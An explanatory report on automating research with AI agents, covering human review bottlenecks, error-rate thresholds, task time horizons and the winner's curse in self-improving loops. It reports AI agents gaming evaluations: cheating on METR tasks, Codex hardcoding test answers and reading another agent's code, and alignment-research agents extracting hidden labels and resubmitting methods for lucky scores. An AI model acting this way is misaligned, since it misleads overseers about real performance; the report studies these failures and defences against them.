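### How fast people can review

Reviewing more papers mainly requires recruiting more people. NeurIPS 2021 had more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers and took four months to decide on 9,122 submissions.

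Agents can create a similar problem for a single lab. Gusev and Bernal Neira used ordinary coding agents on one machine, with subscriptions costing $800 a month. They chose five theoretical areas, from optimisation to the physics of clumping particles, and a sixth, catalysis, where they asked only for proposed experiments. The agents collected papers and had a fresh agent review each result.

In a few weeks, they proposed eight experimental programmes in addition to the 45 potential papers. Of the 45, 22 were complete drafts, nine appeared together in a summary document and 14 existed only as notes. Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed, without measuring it, that each of the 53 items would take three working days to check. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Three days may be too few, because the drafts and other documents alone run to 1,699 pages.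 The reviewer would have to check about 11 pages a day, many of them containing proofs.

If the agents had taken four weeks, about eight full-time experts could have kept up with them. But the researchers estimate that the agents spent most of their time waiting for usage limits to reset, so a lab with a larger computing budget could produce more with the same models.

Anthropic has the same problem with code. *When AI builds itself* (2026) first says that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, but later says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" already. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but reviewers still have to read them.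 If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours.

Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had got past the company's earlier checks. Because the test included only bugs that those checks had missed, it doesn't show whether the AI reviewer could replace the engineers, who may catch other bugs that it would miss.

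Checking can use up some of the time that AI saves, though not necessarily all of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI to filter out bad candidates first, so that experts have fewer to read.

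### Real and nominal review

Gusev and Bernal Neira see independence as one advantage of human reviewers, since people are less likely than another AI model to share an agent's mistakes. This could make even a weak reviewer useful. If AI reviewers let 20 wrong results through, a person who caught 30% of them would stop six. The number could be much lower if the errors that fool AI reviewers also tend to fool people. The planted-error experiments can't show whether they do, because no AI had filtered the papers first.

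The other advantage is accountability. A reviewer who approves flawed work can lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to be careful. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that labs could partly replace both advantages by using reviewing models from different developers and publishing each model's measured error rate.

Accountability also depends on the reviewer actually reading the work. When a result took months to produce, researchers could hardly sign off on far more than they understood. Now they can, and as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a signature looks the same whether or not anyone did the review. They expect a system that relies on human sign-off to accumulate approvals for work that nobody reviewed. Some developers already leave most of the reading to AI. The team behind the AI research system ScientistTwo generated 86 papers and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers, while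 human reviewers read 33.

Monperrus argues that people who have to check work produced at machine speed will rubber-stamp it, so AI should do the checking. This is plausible, but Monperrus offers no measurements of reviewers' behaviour. The argument is strongest against rules that require a person to approve every line or every paper, and weaker against the workflow Zhu and colleagues tested, where three decisions per project could leave a person enough time to consider each one.

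## How low would the error rate have to be to skip human review?

Human review is slow and misses many errors, so it can stop being worthwhile well before an agent's work is perfect. The reliability threshold is the error rate below which the burden of human review outweighs the harm from the errors it would prevent. This threshold depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how much harm a missed error does, so no single number suits all research.

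### The threshold formula

Suppose a fraction p of a loop's outputs are wrong. A reviewer catches a fraction d of those, each review costs c, and each uncaught error costs L. Reviewing one output then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so review pays when

p·d·L > c,

and the reliability threshold is

p* = c / (dL).

Suppose a review takes $200 of an engineer's time and catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes $5,000 of computing and later work. Review then saves money only if the error rate is above 200 / (0.6 × 5,000), or about 6.7%. At an error rate of 10%, each $200 review prevents an average loss of $300, but at 2% it prevents a loss of only $60.

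If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, about the share of planted errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, the threshold would rise to 13.3%. The lab could skip review at this higher error rate only because the review would catch so few errors. If software already rejects crashes and odd-looking results, p and d should describe only the errors that remain.

Review also delays sound work and sometimes rejects it. If w is the cost of delay per output, f is the false reject rate and G is the value of a sound output, review pays when p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·G. The threshold becomes

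p* = (c + w + fG) / (dL + fG).

If each delay costs $100 and the reviewer rejects 10% of sound outputs worth $1,000 each, the threshold in the example rises from 6.7% to 12.9%.

The formula uses the average loss per error, L, which rare disasters can dominate. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $5,000 each and the other costs $50 million, the average is about $55,000 and the simple threshold falls to 0.6%. A lab that estimated L from a few hundred errors would probably miss the expensive one. The threshold would be lower still for a large training run, where any error might waste millions of dollars. L also grows the longer errors go unnoticed, because the loop builds on them.

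The error rate varies between outputs too. Suppose 4% of outputs are wrong overall, but the rate is 15% among the fifth that involve unfamiliar code. The lab should review that fifth and skip most of the rest, where only 1.25% are wrong. It would still need to check a few of the others, because otherwise it would no longer know its error rate. The formula also covers only finding mistakes, not whether someone needs to judge a result's importance or take responsibility for it.

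### Compounding and recovery

Research takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability s, and all n steps must succeed, the project succeeds with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step project succeeds about 37% of the time. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent repairs all those it catches, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the project succeeds about 90% of the time.

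An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and never checked its work would do equally well. On longer projects, however, being able to fix mistakes matters more than accuracy on each step. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right but never fixes its mistakes completes 37% of 1,000-step projects and almost no 10,000-step ones.

Greater accuracy alone only delays the decline in success as projects get longer, but continual repair can stop it. Suppose an agent gets only 99% of steps right but has a 20% chance, at every later step, of noticing and repairing any given mistake. It adds an average of 0.01 mistakes per step, and each lasts about five steps, so the project contains an average of 0.05 unrepaired mistakes at any moment. About 95% of its projects end with no unrepaired mistakes, whether they have 100 steps or 10,000.

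Self-correction works only for mistakes that the agent can notice. If an agent makes about 100 mistakes in a 10,000-step project and one in 20 leaves no sign, about five will remain at the end. The agent must also act on what it notices, and the agents that Fei and colleagues studied often failed to do so.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark calculates how errors compound when AI systems train their successors. Suppose a technique for keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions works 99.9% of the time in each generation. The chance that it has never failed is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that no generation detects and repairs a fault it inherited. That may be realistic if a faulty model would also corrupt the checks on its successor, but it is too pessimistic if independent checks still work.

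### Time horizons

Nobody can count the steps in a typical research task, so researchers measure its length by how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to study how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

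METR's tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curve. In this constant-hazard model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. Its success rate therefore halves at regular intervals, as the amount of a radioactive substance does. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

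S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

and the horizon for any success rate q is T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5). The last column of the table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Horizon if T₅₀ is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

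By a 99% standard, a model that can often do a long day's work would thus be reliable enough to leave unchecked only on ten-minute tasks. Horizons were doubling every seven months in early 2025. Ord estimated that, at that rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent doubling time of 129 days, which would shorten the gap to just over two years.

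Ord took the constant-hazard model's rough fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed less than 1% of the latter. Part of that difference could come from pooling results from people of different abilities.

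### Where the constant-hazard model fails

Hamilton (2026) questioned whether two-hour and two-day tasks really carry the same risk per minute, and fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

This is the constant-hazard model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's evidence that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, those values imply success rates of 20% for an agent and 31% for a person, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

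The correction shortens the horizons estimated for high reliability, because it places more of the failures early in a task. With k at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds, compared with ten minutes without the correction. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

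The 80% horizons are easier to check. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That is 0.18 times the 50% horizon, closer to the 0.15 that Hamilton's curve implies than to the constant-hazard model's 0.32.

A falling risk of failure doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. As Ord pointed out in 2025, the risk would also fall if some tasks were easier than others, since the attempts that survive longest would tend to be on easy tasks. METR's results suggest that differences in difficulty are at least part of the explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

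That pattern lets labs drop some reviews early if they can tell in advance which tasks an agent always gets right. Performance differs by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

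Cutting work into shorter tasks may help less than the models suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as task length rose from two to 30 minutes. A lab that split a 30-minute task into ten three-minute ones might therefore gain little reliability on each, and would need all ten results to be right.

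### Current horizons

Recent models are too capable for METR's older tests to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, but The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depended on how METR scored attempts to cheat. R&D World reported 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considered none of the three figures robust, and it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

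These problems matter if horizons are used to decide when review can stop. METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. According to Metavert, this review found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Automatic scoring alone would have overstated how safe it was to leave the agents unchecked.

Growth in time horizons is better established than their exact values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but systematic errors in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

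*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, presents a broader set of tests that includes longer tasks and some that require judgment. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on software tasks that are checked automatically is therefore weak evidence that the same model can choose research questions without supervision.

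### What forecasters require

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used horizons to predict when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

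A one-year 80% horizon is a demanding requirement. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, a model that met it would fail at about 0.1% of eight-hour tasks under the constant-hazard model, or 0.8% with k at 0.6. Both figures are far below the 6.7% threshold in the earlier example, so a lab with those costs would have no financial reason to review a day's work. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, the cut from three years to one means a model would meet the requirement only about six months sooner.

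By August, the group doubted the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The true requirement could plausibly be lower or higher than a year.

Cotra gives a reason to think it is lower. A year-long software project is usually a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks each, which a team divides among its members. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the tasks. Dividing the work this way would also create natural points to catch errors before they spread. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

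The requirement could also be higher, or have no finite value, because horizon tests omit much of what engineers and researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts adjusting a small language model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. A model could have a very long horizon on the first kind of work and still need supervision on the second.

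Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August and 20 for the Automated Coder. Coding uplift doesn't include an error rate, but a high uplift limits the time for human review. At an uplift of 20, people would have to fit everything they still do, including checking, into a twentieth of the time the work once took.

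### Parity or a limit on harm

The Automated Coder milestone compares AI with the people it would replace. That makes it close to a parity standard, under which AI work can go unreviewed if it is at least as reliable as human work. An absolute standard instead limits the harm that errors may cause, regardless of how well people would have done.

Whether an AI system is as reliable as humans depends on which human work it is compared with. Suppose researchers get 10% of their results wrong and their colleagues catch 60% of those errors. About 4% of the results that get through are then wrong. An AI system with an 8% error rate and no reviewer would be more reliable than the researchers alone but less reliable than the combination of researchers and reviewers it replaced.

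An absolute standard has to take account of volume. If a lab produces N outputs a month and will tolerate losses of H, its unreviewed error rate can be at most

p = H / (N·L).

Suppose a team of engineers makes 100 code changes a month, of which 2% are wrong. Agents then take over the work and make 5,000 changes a month, of which 1% are wrong. The agents pass the parity test because their error rate is lower. But the number of errors rises from two to 50 a month, and if each error costs $5,000, the monthly loss rises from $10,000 to $250,000. If the lab will tolerate a monthly loss of only $50,000, the agents' error rate has to fall to 0.2%.

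Human review would be a poor way to close that gap. Reviewing every change at $200 each would cost $1 million a month and prevent $150,000 of losses. Reviewers who caught 60% of errors would still miss 20, twice the limit. The lab would need a better check, more reliable agents or fewer changes.

Agents can also fail the parity test when review is not worth its cost. Suppose agents get 8% of small experiments wrong, people get 3% wrong, and each error wastes $50 of computing. A $200 review of each experiment would cost more than it saved even if every experiment were wrong, so requiring parity before skipping review would cost the lab money and prevent almost no harm.

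Parity is a reasonable standard when AI replaces people one for one and the usual level of human error is acceptable. It is much less suitable when agents multiply the amount of work or could cause harm that people couldn't. Clark's example calls for an absolute standard, because people have no record of keeping 500 generations of AI systems under control. The more serious the possible harm, the lower the acceptable error rate, and the harder it is to show that a system meets it, because very rare errors may not appear in any test of practical size.

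## What goes wrong when an automated loop keeps whatever scores best?

A loop that keeps its highest-scoring results tends to keep its luckiest ones, so the error rate can be much higher among kept results than among runs in general. This happens even if the agent makes no mistakes. A reviewer who read only the winning change would find nothing wrong with it, because the luck only shows when the change is compared with all the losing attempts.

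### The winner's curse

Suppose a loop tries many changes to a model and scores each one. The score is the change's true effect on accuracy, which nobody can observe directly, plus random error from the seed and the choice of test questions. The best-scoring change tends to have a smaller true effect than its score, which is called the winner's curse.

Assume that true effects average zero with variance s², that measurement errors average zero with variance n², and that both follow bell curves. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, scores have variance s² + n², and the covariance between scores and true effects is s². Dividing the covariance by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the best prediction, so a change that scores x has an expected true effect of

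x · s² / (s² + n²).

The fraction measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the changes. It is 1 when measurement is perfect and 0 when all the changes are equally good, in which case the best score is due only to luck.

With 1,000 ideas, s = 0.1 percentage points and n = 0.3, scores have a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.0 point. The fraction is 0.01 / 0.10, so the winner's true value is only about 0.1 points. The best idea in the pool has a true value of about 0.32 points, but the loop will rarely pick it.

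Most ideas may also do harm. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. If the average idea in the example lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the winner scores about 0.8 but lowers accuracy by 0.1. A change would have to score above 1.8 points for its expected effect to be positive.

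The formula depends on the bell curves. If a few ideas are truly excellent, a very high score is more likely to be real. Hu and Tang's data had the opposite shape, with occasional disastrous rewrites, but a version of the formula still worked fairly well. When they chose each round's best rewrite by its score on 16 questions, its real advantage over the others was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

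### Stacking wins

If the loop repeats this search ten times, building on each winner and remeasuring the current version each round, it will report a total gain of about 10 points, but the real gain will be about 1 point.

A loop can even lower the true score while appearing to make steady progress. Suppose every proposal lowers the true score by 0.1 points, the measurement error is still 0.3, and the loop tests four proposals per round. At least one proposal will appear to help in 84% of rounds. After 100 rounds, the loop will have kept about 84 changes, each with a positive measured gain, and the true score will have fallen by more than 8 points.

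Real loops usually test every candidate on the same questions, so the current version keeps its lucky score and later candidates must beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may block some real improvements, but it also limits how much errors can accumulate. In their runs with 16 questions, the current version's score was about 14 points too high after 11 to 20 rounds.

### Goodhart's law

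Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. Some researchers, including Hu and Tang, count the winner's curse as a form of it, but the two problems need different remedies. Retesting the winner on fresh questions will usually expose a lucky score, but it won't reveal a metric that rewards the wrong thing, because the winner will score just as well again.

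In the example above, raising the number of ideas from 10 to 1,000 doubles the winner's true value, from 0.05 to 0.10 points, even though its score is more exaggerated. But when a metric departs from the goal, extra searching can make the result worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2022 with reward models, which predict how much people will like a chatbot's answers. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they used a smaller model to pick the best of many answers, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores typically rose and then fell. They fitted the large model's scores with the curve

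R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's usual answers, and α and β are constants. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder after that makes the answers worse.

Coding agents can depart from the goal more directly, by writing answers into their programs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) modelled a loop on Karpathy's autoresearch and had agents write programs that used a rough transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone had recited. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour. Codex's error score averaged 0.007 and Claude Code's 0.078, but Codex had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers into each of its programs, many of them answers to individual test recordings, whereas Claude Code had written none. The loop tested the programs on the same recordings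 the agents used to develop them, and its failure reports included the correct answers.

The researchers then withheld 107 of the 258 recordings from the agents, removed the answers from the reports, told the agents about the hidden test and isolated each run. The memorisation stopped, but they made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

Codex still scored much better on the visible recordings than on the hidden ones. But its programs were slightly better than Claude's at identifying and splitting verses in the hidden recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Most of Codex's extra tuning didn't help on the hidden recordings, but it didn't noticeably hurt either. One Codex program wrongly treated ordinary speech as recitation, which was enough to make Codex's average full score worse than Claude's. The best program replaced a hand-built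 system in the real application, so a loop that overfits can still produce something useful.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents chose their own methods for tackling weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model using only the imperfect judgments of a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

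Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small Qwen models as teacher and student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

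Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents selected methods using the same test questions that produced this figure. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions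 helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, and the best method also worked on other subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers tuned both methods' settings for the new tasks, so these scores may be somewhat high too.

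The production test was less successful. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored only 0.78 on the original task, so the 0.97 method may never have had a production test. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and they tried only one way of doing it. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. Averaging over more seeds would not fix this.

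People did more than set the direction, which Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself* as their only meaningful role. That description is fair for the design of individual experiments, but people also supplied the datasets, models, baselines and scoring system. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these, the agents converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. People also found and disqualified cheating that none of them had predicted.

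*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August, separated selection from testing more carefully. Agents trained small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, and tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark that they had kept hidden. They then tested the chosen methods on larger models and with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations. They hadn't used Petri for selection, so its results were free of the winner's curse. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri tests.

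The comparison with people was less even. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for human researchers. But the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biased that figure upwards.

### How much loops overstate their gains

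Hu and Tang measured the overstatement by testing every final instruction on 600 questions that the loop had never used. In their main study, whose design they fixed in advance, final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the loop chose instructions using 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

They also tested GEPA, a widely used tool for improving a model's instructions, and loops that began with an already competent instruction. The table shows the results with 16 selection questions. In TREC, the model classifies questions. In Banking77, it classifies bank customers' requests, and in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems.

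| Loop and task | Reported gain (points) | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Self-rewriting, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Keeping changes that don't help doesn't always lower a loop's final accuracy. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest land. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds each, a loop that kept the best-scoring change each time made about 390 changes, of which 75 (19%) brought no real improvement. Using 10,000 evaluation examples instead of 2,000 barely reduced the number of these changes, from 75 to 71. Yet the loop's final accuracy was as good as that of a much stricter method that kept no such changes.

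The useless changes probably did little damage because many had effects close to zero. They would matter more to someone trying to learn why the program improved, since about one in five of the apparent lessons would be wrong.

Repeating whole runs can also expose a lucky result. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of agents learning to detect faked medical images, the best configuration scored 87.0. Two more runs scored 76.5 and 74.5, which lowered the average to 79.3, no better than a version that learned nothing. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), training a model on its own majority answers gained 4 points with one seed but lost 2.8 and 1 with two others. Another self-training method gained at least 5.6 points with all three seeds, so some gains in these loops hold up.

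### Why benchmarks have held up better than feared

Human researchers have also reused the same benchmarks for years, with less harm than the theory might suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new tests, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over, as Bertran, Roth and Wu recount in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). The old scores overstated how accurate the models would be on new images, but were still a good guide to which models were better. Roelofs and colleagues found little serious overfitting in more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle.

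Bertran and colleagues found the same for AI agents. They gave Claude agents eight tasks, including image recognition and training language models, and let them use validation scores for up to several hundred attempts. Scores on hidden data stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

One likely reason is that these tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples each. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 10 percentage points with 16 questions but 0.6 with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues suggest another reason, that successful strategies are simple. A strategy that can be described briefly has little room for quirks of the validation data. When they described an agent's strategy in 32 tokens (short chunks of text) and gave the description to a new agent without access to the validation data, the new agent came within 5% of the original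 result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

The agents could overfit when conditions encouraged it. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. Some agents had trained on the validation data. These conditions were deliberately extreme, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overfit in ordinary research.

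### Held-out tests

A held-out test is a set of data that the loop never uses to choose anything. Before the search begins, someone sets aside some of the questions where the agents cannot reach them. When the search ends, a separate program scores both the starting version and the final version on those questions. The gain to report is the difference between the two scores, along with its standard error.

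Hu and Tang found that testing on even 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the gains reported by loops that had selected on 16 questions. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, and the extra testing took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

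Held-out questions stop being held-out once their scores influence a choice. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated research system and acknowledges this risk in its design, since the same evaluation set guides the search for errors, the choice of model and the decision to stop. Agents can also get around a separation that isn't enforced. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' study, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through a shared code history. The researchers discarded that run and gave each new one a separate copy of the project, with no test data on the disk.

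### Repeat runs and noise floors

A noise floor is how much scores could easily differ by chance alone. A lab finds it by running the unchanged program several times with different seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. The lab then decides how large a gain must be for the loop to keep it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for spacecraft control problems that does this before it credits any improvement.

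*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports such a measurement for a version of autoresearch that runs on a small Apple computer. Across 26 five-minute runs, the same program's score had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Making the network smaller brought a gain about nine times that size, which is large enough to detect in a single run, but many smaller improvements would not be. The noise could be quite different on a faster machine, because the unchanged program had time for only 20 training steps on this one.

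The floor has to be well above one standard deviation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined tests of a tool for interpreting the inner workings of language models. One accuracy score had a standard deviation of 0.002 over five runs, but two single-run scores had to differ by 0.008 to be reliably different, because both scores contain noise and five runs give only a rough estimate of how much. That threshold applies to comparing two versions chosen in advance. With 1,000 candidates and no real differences between them, the best score would still be about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

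Instead of repeating every experiment, a lab can repeat only those that score best the first time. In the earlier example, running all 1,000 ideas nine times each would take 9,000 runs and raise the winner's expected true value from 0.10 to 0.23 points. The lab could get about the same result with 1,720 runs by running each idea once and then running the top 20 another 36 times each. It should ignore the first scores when choosing among those 20, because scores high enough to make the shortlist tend to be inflated by luck.

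### Tests that reveal less

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for loops that need to consult held-out data many times. For each candidate, a program compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the agent learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering after it has revealed a set number of large differences.

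Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, is a leaderboard that shows a new score, rounded, only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so an agent can't raise its score by accumulating tiny accidental gains.

Bertran and colleagues cut the feedback further, to a single yes or no on whether the candidate beat the best so far. This limits overfitting because an agent can receive only so many different sequences of answers. If there are N possible sequences and m validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate is within

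√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

of the true one. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement. The logarithm makes that number manageable, and with 5,000 examples the margin is 4.7 points. It would be 2.4 points for a single model chosen in advance. The agents did at least as well on all eight tasks with yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

Sun and colleagues' stricter method also returns only the decision to keep or drop a change. It requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, to account for all the decisions that could have led to the current candidate. It kept about 96 changes over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, and none was false. These guarantees cover only overfitting to the sample of questions. They don't help if the questions measure the wrong thing, or if the agent finds another way to see the answers.

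### Counting the attempts

A reader can't judge a winning score without knowing how many attempts it beat. Suppose none of a loop's ideas has any effect, and the measurement error is again 0.3 points.

| Number of attempts | Expected best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |

A gain of 0.9 points would be strong evidence from a single planned experiment, but unremarkable as the best result of 1,000 experiments. That number has to include failed ideas, extra seeds, repeated submissions of the same method, and attempts by other agents working on the same problem. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, and in some of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

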